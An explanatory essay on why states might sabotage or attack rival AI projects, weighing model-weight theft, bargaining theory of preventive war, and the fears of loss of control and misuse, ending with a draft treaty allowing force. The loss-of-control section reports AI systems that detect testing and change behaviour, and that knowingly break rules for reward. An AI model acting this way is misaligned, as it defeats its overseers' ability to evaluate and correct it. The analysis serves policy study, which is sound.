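# Preventive action against rival AI projects driven by fear of loss of control and misuse

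## Model weights, theft and the kinds of preventive action

Preventive action against a rival's AI project means any hostile step, from covert sabotage to a military strike, that a state takes to stop the project before the danger it fears arrives. The state may fear that the rival will use AI to dominate it. It may also fear that the rival's system will escape control or reach people who would use it to do great harm. Both fears change if the state expects someone to steal the system.

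Suppose the intelligence service of state A learns that a laboratory in state B is perhaps six months from finishing a very powerful AI system. A's experts think the laboratory tests too little and could not control the system if it misbehaved. They also expect thieves working for a third government or a criminal gang to copy the system soon after it is finished, though A's own spies might steal a copy first. A has the means to damage the project. What would it gain by doing so?

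A's strike incentive is what it expects to gain from the action minus what it expects to lose. A cannot estimate this incentive without knowing what a thief would obtain.

### What theft transfers

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights little by little to improve its outputs.

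*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, singles out the weights as the asset to guard because they combine all the computing power, data and training methods the developer has paid for. According to the report, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, required computing work that would take a single graphics chip thousands of years. It cost $78 million, compared with close to $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

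Copying a model costs almost nothing by comparison. Leading models in 2024 took up terabytes of storage, which fit on a few ordinary hard disks. Their size helps the defender somewhat, because such a large outgoing transfer is easier to notice and block than a short document. But a successful theft leaves the original in place, and the owner has no way to take the copy back.

According to RAND, a thief also needs the model's architecture and chips to run stolen weights. The architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a competent engineer may be able to infer it from the weights. The number of chips needed depends on how much the thief wants to use the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that a thousand tokens, or about 750 words of text, cost less than half a US cent to produce, so getting answers to a few questions takes little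 hardware. Running thousands of copies day and night takes something like a data centre, which is much easier for a large state to obtain than for a gang.

A model's weights do not include the knowledge of how to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stolen weights, which give a thief a model to run and adapt immediately without doing any research, from stolen training methods, which give the capacity to build models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Using stolen methods this way requires chips, data and engineers, although a thief without these could sell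 the methods to someone else.

Stolen weights lose value over time if the thief doesn't also have the methods used to produce them, because B's laboratory keeps improving its models. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. However, weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

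Theft also differs from open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After an open release, guarding particular copies is pointless, and every government knows that the model is out. After a theft, there may be only one extra holder, whether a state, company, group or person, and perhaps nobody else knows. That holder can keep the copy private or pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens the dangers of stolen closed weights to those of open ones, but considers theft worse in two respects, because closed models are on average more capable and the stolen copy may come without any of the developer's protective measures. A thief is also free of the constraints that reputation, customers and courts place on a legitimate company.

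Imitation is a third route, and it needs no access to the weights. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) describes an attacker who sends the target model many inputs, collects the responses and trains a substitute on the pairs. The substitute behaves like the original without being a copy of it, and the imitator has to pay for its training. Researchers have also recovered one layer and some other parameter information from commercial models for less than $20, but that is only a fragment of a model. Imitation depends on querying the model, so a system that B keeps inside its laboratory is much less exposed to it than a public product.

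The public record gives A little evidence for judging how likely the theft it expects is, so A would be acting on a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Victims and thieves both have reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

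### Prevention and pre-emption

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive from preventive attacks. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, defines an attack as pre-emptive when a state believes that its enemy is about to attack and that striking first is better than being struck. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. An attack is preventive when a state acts against a danger that is still forming because it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the military balance to shift against it. Examples include Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

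The study treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks as two ends of a continuum, but international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects that defence for a preventive one.

The philosopher Ezekiel Vergara argues in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* that certainty, rather than time, separates pre-emption from prevention. On this view, a war is pre-emptive when the wrong it answers is certain to come, however far off. This would widen what counts as pre-emption, but it would probably not help A, because A's fear rests on several guesses about how powerful the system will be, how badly B will manage it and whether thieves will succeed.

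On the usual definitions, A is contemplating prevention, because B is six months from finishing the system and there is no sign of an attack. A strike would be pre-emption if B had finished the system and were preparing to use it in an attack next week.

RAND's *Striking First* argues that the appeal of an early attack depends on how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise strike and how much better off the attacker will be for going first. Both factors assume an enemy who intends to attack. If A fears an accident in B's laboratory, or a theft from it by a criminal gang, B may have no hostile intent. A would then be attacking B over harm that B's AI or the thieves might cause. A can still make the same calculation, using the likelihood of that harm instead of the likelihood of an enemy attack, but the political and legal case is harder to make to other governments.

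### The range of hostile actions

Mueller, the lead author of the 2006 study, deliberately defines preventive attack loosely in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The definition covers armed force and related means, such as cyberattacks, that fall outside normal peaceful competition. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, their power supply, the models themselves or the people who build and finance them.

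Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arrange the options by severity. They do so as part of their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Their range has five steps:

- Espionage, in which an intelligence service finds out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
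- Covert sabotage, which quietly spoils the work so that the finished model disappoints. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may put the result down to bad luck.
- Open cyberattack, which visibly disrupts data centres or the power plants that serve them.
- Physical attack on the same facilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is probably unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

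Espionage alone does not stop a project, so it is not preventive action in the sense used here, though every later step depends on it. Theft of weights is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues put it on the same rung as covert sabotage in their example of an escalation ladder. It is certainly a hostile act, but it leaves the victim's project running and gives another party the model. A project that steals a rival's model narrows the gap between them but does nothing to make the rival's system safer.

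A may prefer theft to an attack. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach the most advanced AI first because it believes it could put the technology to better use. China would then prioritize espionage, and attacking those companies could be counterproductive.

An action's negative consequences for A depend largely on its severity and on attribution, meaning how quickly and clearly B can establish who did it. The more destructive or outrageous the act, the stronger the responses B can consider. A missile strike leaves little doubt about who is responsible, but B may never identify who was behind quiet tampering. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI targets require very little investment, and a state may try such an attack even when it will probably fail.

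The security of B's laboratory affects A's ability to interfere as well as thieves' ability to steal the weights. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that a standoff based on threats of sabotage needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep out non-state actors (terrorists, criminals, companies or individuals not working for a government) but weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere. B's laboratory may be so poorly protected that both A and the thieves can get in.

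### The power motive and the danger motive

The power motive is the wish to stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether an AI that transformed the global balance of power could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. A state that expects to fall far behind may believe that its survival is at risk. Mueller notes that a state that already has the most advanced AI might also attack, to keep others from catching up. In both cases the state fears a rival that controls its AI and profits from it, so the motive would be strongest if the rival's system worked perfectly and obeyed every order.

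The danger motive is the wish to stop a system that could harm everyone, including its owner. One source of such harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. People might hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, or one person might deliberately set a capable system loose. Of the routes they describe, they link intelligence recursion most closely to competition between states. In this process, AI systems do AI research by themselves, and each generation builds the next too fast for anyone to supervise. They think a full-speed recursion with present safeguards would probably lead to loss of control. Barnett and Scher use "loss of control" for the extreme outcome, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own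 goals, but the definition here also includes smaller failures.

The other source is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The danger of misuse depends heavily on who holds the system. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, worries somewhat less about states that develop biological or chemical weapons with AI than about individuals, non-state groups and laboratory accidents, partly because states can deter one another from using such weapons. Barnett and Scher also count careless use as misuse. Under the definition used here, accidentally losing control of a stolen model counts as loss of control, even though the theft was deliberate.

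As long as only B holds the model weights, stopping B's project addresses both A's fear of loss of control and its fear of misuse, so A hardly needs to know which fear it is acting on. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other states are in peril whether a rival loses control of its AI or keeps control of a powerful system.

If A expects several states to steal B's model soon, it might fear B's power less but fear loss of control and misuse more. Theft would make B's advantage smaller or shorter. It would also give the system to more holders, some of them less careful than B, and each could lose control of it or use it for an attack. But B would keep its methods and its engineers, so it might open up a new lead within months. And if A thinks that B alone is already likely to cause a catastrophe, a few more holders may add little to its fear.

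So it is unclear whether the expectation of theft raises or lowers A's incentive to strike. That depends on how much the expectation changes each motive, how much weight A gives to each, and whether attacking B's laboratory could still keep the system from the thieves.

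## The fear of being overtaken, and how expected theft weakens it

Political scientists have studied for decades why a state might start a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. Their explanation closely fits A's power motive and gives a rough way to estimate how much expected theft should weaken it.

### Why a peaceful deal can fail

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that suits both better than fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. Suppose that everything A and B disagree about is worth 100 points a year, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the prize. A can then expect 48 points a year from a war and B can expect 32, for a total of 80,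 while peace leaves 100 to divide. A deal that gives A 55 points and B 45 is better for both.

Fearon gives two reasons why rational governments may still fight. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan too weak to dare attack. Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians believed, but Russia had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. B's laboratory is in a similar position if it wants to show A what its system can and cannot do.

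The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose both governments know that B's AI system will raise B's chance of winning a war from 40 to 80 per cent next year. From then on B could expect 64 points a year from fighting, so it will not settle for less, and A can keep at most 36. A can expect 48 a year if it fights now. To avoid this war, B might promise to leave A 50 points a year for ever. But once B has the system it will do better by breaking the promise, and no court or world government can hold B to it. B could let A have all 100 points this year, while B is still weak, but one good year doesn't make up for a permanent loss if A cares enough about the future.

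Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power must be. Write *d* for the share of the prize that war destroys and Δ for the rise in B's chance of winning. If both states are patient, A prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what A gains by fighting before the shift instead of after it, and the right side is what the war wastes. In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2, so A attacks. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in B's chance of winning is enough to make A attack. If it would destroy a third, the rise must exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half, A should not attack even if B is about to go from certain defeat to certain victory.

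The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift within a single period is larger than the surplus that peace leaves to divide. When power shifts slowly, the rising state has more time, while still weak, to compensate its rival, so it needs to promise less for later.

Fearon had earlier derived a similar condition for a war whose cost falls only once. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight that states give to next year compared with this one, the declining state attacks when

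δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

For patient states, δ is close to 1, so the right side is tiny unless war is extremely damaging. The loss of bargaining power is permanent, so fighting one war to avoid it can be worthwhile, even if the war does great damage.

In both versions, A attacks even though it doesn't expect B to attack it later. As Fearon points out, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. B only has to ask for more when it can get more, and A can predict that about almost any government, not just an especially greedy or hostile one.

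The historical evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, but he reads 1914 more cautiously. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless. Yet they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive probably made them much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

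### How likely an attack over AI would be

Burdette and Demelash apply this way of thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes the RAND study, four variables determine the pressure for a preventive attack:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
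- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The pressure is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. This agrees with Powell's condition, but the RAND study adds a choice between kinds of attack. In the simple models, A can only fight a decisive war or do nothing, but in practice A could also sabotage B's project. Sabotage would destroy far less than a war and so be easier to justify, but it might only postpone the shift in power.

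Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which the pressure might lead to war, and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Although the state that is behind has more to fear, a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and how much it would lose by sharing it. It may also be strong enough to attack without losing much. A, by contrast, would be risking war over a system that B has not finished and that may fall short of expectations.

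Nuclear weapons are a further reason to expect caution. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would need a very complicated operation to work the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, even a much richer and better-armed B could not safely invade a nuclear-armed A, so B's bargaining advantage would be smaller than its lead in AI suggests. If B also has nuclear weapons, an attack on B could destroy so much that no realistic shift in power would justify it.

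Not everyone accepts the low estimate. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's theory, but finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that authors differ widely, with Burdette at the low end and Hendrycks at the high end. Since optimists and pessimists can both use the same theory, much of their disagreement is probably about how large, sudden and lasting the shift in power will be.

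Leaders have to decide before the shift happens, so their beliefs about it matter more than the shift itself. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025) describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Keeping policymakers ignorant about powerful AI seems irresponsible, but convincing them of its importance could make them more willing to attack.

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could solve the commitment problem by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. A government can make a promise more believable by staking its reputation on it. In their model, this restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain by dominating its rivals. That gain might be enormous. A restrained leader can also make a sincere promise and then lose office to someone who wants to break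 it.

In their model, a threatened state that is uncertain about its rival's future intentions should hold back as long as the chance that the rival turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from conflict divided by the loss from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as a conflict now, the state can tolerate a risk of up to 10 per cent. Anything that makes domination less complete or less permanent raises that limit.

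### Theft as an alternative to attack

If A expects to steal B's model, the shift in power on which these calculations depend is smaller. Suppose A is confident that its spies can copy the model as soon as it is finished. B's chance of winning a war might then rise only from 40 to 50 per cent. A could keep 60 points a year in peace, compared with 48 from attacking now. In Powell's condition, 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.08, well below the 0.2 that war would destroy, so A no longer has a reason to attack.

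Theft can reduce A's fear even if it only shortens B's lead. Patell and Guest observe that a state may expect to catch up with the United States eventually, and promises of restraint would then have to hold only until it does. Theft is one way to catch up. In their model, if theft halved what A stood to lose from B's lead, A could tolerate a 20 per cent risk of aggression by B instead of 10 per cent.

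Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, present theft as an alternative to attack. People who want the United States to race towards superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres and chip factories, perhaps in the hope of keeping the war limited. They mention a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, although players in a game face no real risk when they attack.

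Instead of attacking, the rivals might steal the project's research and model weights, which could close much of the gap quickly and at little cost. If the theft succeeds, the rivals keep pace and the United States gains little from racing, but if it fails, the project may provoke an attack. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that espionage could make a lead short-lived.

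Fearon describes an older, voluntary version of the same remedy. A rising state may want to transfer some of the sources of its new strength to its rival, if it can do so reliably, to avoid being attacked. European powers in earlier centuries sometimes let a rival take territory to balance their own gains. If A steals B's AI model, the effect on the balance of power is similar, but B has not consented. The theft might even make B safer, at least from an attack by A.

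The size of the effect depends on how one counts the costs of war. With the same chances of winning, a δ of 0.9, and a war that costs A one year's worth of everything in dispute, Fearon's formula gives A a gain from attacking equivalent to 3.1 years' worth without theft. With theft, the gain is only 0.4. The strike incentive falls by almost nine-tenths but does not disappear, because in Fearon's model B makes all the demands and leaves A barely willing to accept them. Expected theft weakens the power motive in both models but removes it completely only in Powell's.

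### When theft does not reassure

These calculations assume that A gets the model and can use it about as well as B. Neither is certain.

Even if A steals B's AI, it may not have enough chips to match B. If B gains its advantage by running millions of copies as researchers, engineers and analysts, A will not match that with a tenth of the hardware. In the example, if B still had a 65 per cent chance of winning after a successful theft, A would keep 48 points a year. A could expect the same from attacking now, so even a guaranteed theft would not make waiting more attractive.

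The theft may also fail. If A would get 60 points a year after a successful theft and 36 after a failed one, waiting is better than attacking only if the theft has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. And A may not learn that its spies have failed until B's system is running, when an attack is much more dangerous. Waiting is less risky for a government that already has agents inside the laboratory than for one that only hopes to recruit some.

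B will probably try to keep the spies out. Katzke and Futerman think that perfect security is impossible, since people make mistakes, take bribes or change their minds, and they point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that extreme security measures such as isolated computers and close surveillance are expensive and may put off talented researchers, and that putting everything in one place makes the project easier to destroy in a single attack. But in the example, security only has to push the chance of theft below one half to change A's decision. B could promise to leave its laboratory open enough for A to keep up, but, as with all its other promises, B could break this one as soon as it has something worth guarding.

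Even a successful theft may come too late if AI progress is very fast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research. Suppose A needs three months to steal B's model and put it to work. By the time A is using the stolen copy, B's newest system will be about 19 per cent more capable if B's systems double in capability every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month. A could keep stealing newer versions, but each theft brings another delay.

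This creates a difficulty for Katzke and Futerman's argument. They hold that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if capability leapt extremely rapidly or suddenly, because otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects. But stolen weights go out of date fastest during such a leap. Theft is most useful for keeping pace when progress is gradual, and A then has less reason to attack.

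A short lead can also be dangerous because the leader may attack before losing it. Suppose B finishes its system and has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, but expects A to steal the model within a year and reduce that chance to 50 per cent. B is now the state in decline. It could expect 64 points a year from attacking at once, but at most 60 from peace after the theft, so by Powell's condition B should attack. A can foresee that such an attack would leave it with an expected 16 points a year, and would do better to strike before B's system is ready. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The expectation of theft therefore reassures A only if the theft comes early or B can do nothing decisive in the meantime.

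Secrecy adds another risk. A will want to hide a successful theft so that B doesn't fix the security flaw that allowed it. B may then believe that it still has a large lead, make demands based on that lead, and mistake A's refusal for a bluff. Russia made a similar mistake about Japan in 1904. A could correct B's mistake by revealing the theft, but it would lose some of the theft's benefit.

Expected theft therefore weakens the power motive most when A has plenty of chips and good spies, and when AI progress is gradual enough for a stolen model to remain useful. A large state close behind the leader fits this description better than a small one far behind.

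In both Fearon's and Powell's models, only war destroys any of the prize, but the danger motive concerns harm that B's system could do in peacetime. A stolen copy might let A bargain with B as an equal, but it would not protect A from an accident in B's laboratory.

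## The fear that a rival's AI will escape control or be misused

Hendrycks and colleagues combine the fear of an accident with the fear of domination. They argue that if B is racing to build an AI far more powerful than any other, its rival A has a reason to stop the project whether or not B can control the system. If B loses control, the system threatens everyone's survival, including A's. If B keeps control, it can use the system to dominate A, which also puts A's survival at risk.

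Only the second branch of this argument depends on relative power, because B must be well ahead of A to dominate it. An uncontrolled system could be deadly even to a country richer and better armed than B.

Some simple arithmetic shows how the two branches fit together. Write *q* for the chance that B loses control, *L* for what A would lose in the catastrophe that followed, and *D* for what A would lose if B kept control and dominated it. If A lets the project continue, its expected loss is

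*qL* + (1 − *q*)*D*.

If domination were as bad for A as catastrophe, *q* wouldn't affect A's expected loss, and A wouldn't need to know how careful B is. Suppose instead that A would lose 100 points in a catastrophe and 40 under domination. If *q* is 10 per cent, A's expected loss is 46 points, with 10 from loss of control and 36 from domination. If A can halve the harm of domination by stealing B's model, the expected loss falls to 28 points, 10 of them still from loss of control.

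Better safety work by B reduces A's expected loss only slightly, because B can use a well-controlled system against A. If B cuts *q* from 10 to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls from 46 to about 41. B's safety work would greatly reassure a government that mainly fears accidents, but not one that mainly fears domination.

### How the danger motive differs from the power motive

The danger motive can apply to a weak state, a company or an ally, while the power motive applies to rivals strong enough to threaten A. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little supervision, even its allies would have good reason for alarm. In the calculation above, *D* might be close to zero for an ally, but *qL* would be the same as for an enemy.

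An attack is also riskier against some targets than others. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might risk war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A small state without nuclear weapons is a much less dangerous target, and an ally may give way to diplomatic pressure. The danger motive might therefore most easily lead A to use force against countries it has no other reason to fear. But few such countries currently have enough chips to build a very powerful system themselves.

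Catching up with B does not remove the danger. Barnett and Scher argue that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and either could lose control of it. The promises of restraint that Patell and Guest study likewise address only the fear of domination. Patell and Guest also warn that foreign governments might develop AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. If A and B each run a project with an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. A could therefore lose most of its fear of B's power by catching up with its own project, but nearly double the danger to itself.

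Because B shares the danger, A may be able to persuade B to stop. The danger motive may begin with a disagreement about facts, whereas the power motive creates a commitment problem that better information does not solve. If A has evidence that B's system deceives its testers, and B believes the evidence, B has its own reasons to stop. A threat could be less effective than a warning here, because it would suggest that A only wants to hold B back. Even a sincere warning may fail if B suspects exaggeration or if A cannot show its evidence without exposing its spies.

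B may also know about the danger and accept it. If the project succeeds, B gets most of the benefits, while A gets little or nothing for the risk it bore. If B would lose 100 points in a catastrophe and gain 50 from success, it gains on average by continuing as long as the chance of catastrophe is below one in three.

B may also believe that someone else will build the system if it doesn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. A warning won't change the mind of someone who thinks this way, so A might have to offer to stop its own project if B stops too.

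If state A fears that its rival B will dominate it, A can consistently want to stop B and still want to lead the AI race itself. But if A destroys B's laboratory because it fears loss of control, consistency may require A to give up equally risky methods too. A could answer that its own project is safer, or that it would slow down once it no longer had to compete with B. Either answer might be true. A could support the first by letting outsiders inspect its laboratory, and the second by slowing down.

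### Loss of control

B's intentions have little effect on the risk that it will lose control of its AI. That risk depends on whether its engineers can make the system do what they want, which current methods don't guarantee. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

Rendall and colleagues explain why training doesn't solve the problem. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system receives rewards for doing what its trainers want. The trainers see what it does but mostly don't know why. Many different goals could lead to the same behaviour during training, so the system may act differently in the outside world. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. Investigations of incidents in 2026 found AI systems knowingly breaking rules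 in pursuit of reward.

So even an honest and careful B may not know how dangerous its system is, and A, which must rely on spies and public statements, will usually know less. Neither side can measure *q* the way engineers measure the failure rate of a machine they have tested thousands of times.

This ignorance matters most during intelligence recursion, when AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a laboratory running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year. B could not rehearse the later stages without risking the disaster it wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution, which needs constant correction, and reject the idea that researchers could solve the problem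 permanently in advance.

This danger depends less on how many actors hold a copy of B's model than on what each does with it. A government adds little danger by running its copy under close supervision, but it may add a great deal by giving the copy free access to the internet or having it work on building a successor.

### Misuse

The risk of misuse depends most on the intentions of whoever has the AI. Threats of retaliation can restrain B's government, but Barnett and Scher note that such threats have little effect on some non-state actors, such as suicide terrorists.

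Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite its limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A similar group with a capable AI might get step-by-step help with a far deadlier biological weapon. By early 2025, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, some leading systems without safeguards against such uses already outperformed experts on many tests of virology knowledge. These tests don't show that a group could make and spread a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

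Attackers may also have an advantage over defenders. A new pathogen can spread while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water companies often run old software that they cannot easily update, so an AI that finds security flaws could help attackers long before the companies fix them.

Developers can reduce misuse by training a system to refuse harmful requests and by checking who its customers are. These measures do little against a thief who runs a private copy and can remove its safeguards. They also don't ensure that the system stays under control. Nor does control prevent misuse, since a perfectly obedient system would pose little risk of escaping but would also obey a terrorist.

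The risk that AI will be misused can rise steeply with the number of actors who have it. If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is just under 10 per cent with ten actors and 63 per cent with a hundred. In practice the risk would vary widely between actors, and one terrorist group might add more than ten governments.

Hendrycks and colleagues would threaten rival states with sabotage, but against terrorists they would rely on keeping chips, weights and dangerous AI services out of reach. By the same logic, misuse usually gives A a weaker reason than loss of control to attack B's laboratory. If B guards its system well, terrorists cannot easily use it, so A may do better to help B with security than to bomb the laboratory. But guarding the weights against outsiders would not protect anyone from a system that escapes by itself.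 A has a stronger case for attacking if B plans to use the system as a weapon or give it to people who would.

### How much risk is acceptable

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a future AI race with an episode from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The project's scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk they should accept, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead.

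Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states racing to build superintelligence might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. If several states took the same gamble, the total risk would be higher still.

The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because the physicists could calculate the risk from what they knew about nuclear reactions. Nobody has a similar theory of how an advanced AI will behave, so current estimates are mostly opinions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. B could therefore exceed Compton's limit without being reckless by its own experts' standards,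 simply because they cannot rule out a much larger risk.

Compton's limit also answers a different question from A's. It concerns whether B should go ahead, whereas A has to decide whether to attack. If *q*′ is the chance of catastrophe after an attack and *C* is what the attack would cost A, the danger motive alone favours attacking only when

(*q* − *q*′)*L* > *C*.

Suppose again that A would lose 100 points in a catastrophe. If covert sabotage would lose A 2 points, it is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. A missile strike with a one in five chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war would have an expected loss of 20 points, so A should not launch it even to eliminate a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. B's project could therefore be thousands of times riskier than Compton's standard allows and still not be risky enough to justify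 an open attack.

### Force as a way to enforce a ban

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* magazine for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his view that if a country outside the agreement broke the ban, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The proposal assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress in time and that stopping it would hold back systems smarter than people.

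Yudkowsky proposed an attack by states that had already agreed to ban their own dangerous work, which A has not done. Applying the ban to themselves might make those states more believable, but the country they attacked would not have accepted it.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have since written a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors could check these limits without first deciding whether a particular system was dangerous.

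Article XII of the draft allows members to use force in what it calls "Protective Actions", on these main terms:

- A member needs credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is breaking the treaty's rules to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to do so.
- Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.
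- Members may then sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and they must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- They may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, overthrowing a government or pursuing wider military aims.
- They must publish their purpose, their targets and the conditions for stopping, and they must stop when the threat has gone.
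- Other members do not retaliate against an action that meets these terms. The treaty's Executive Council reviews every action, and can call for sanctions or require the attacker to give up AI hardware if it broke the rules.

Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They prefer to state it openly because clear terms should deter violations better and make abuse harder.

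The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence and describes them as possibly pre-emptive. But many would be preventive, because they do not require an attack to be imminent. Members would therefore have to accept a broader idea of self-defence than international law usually does.

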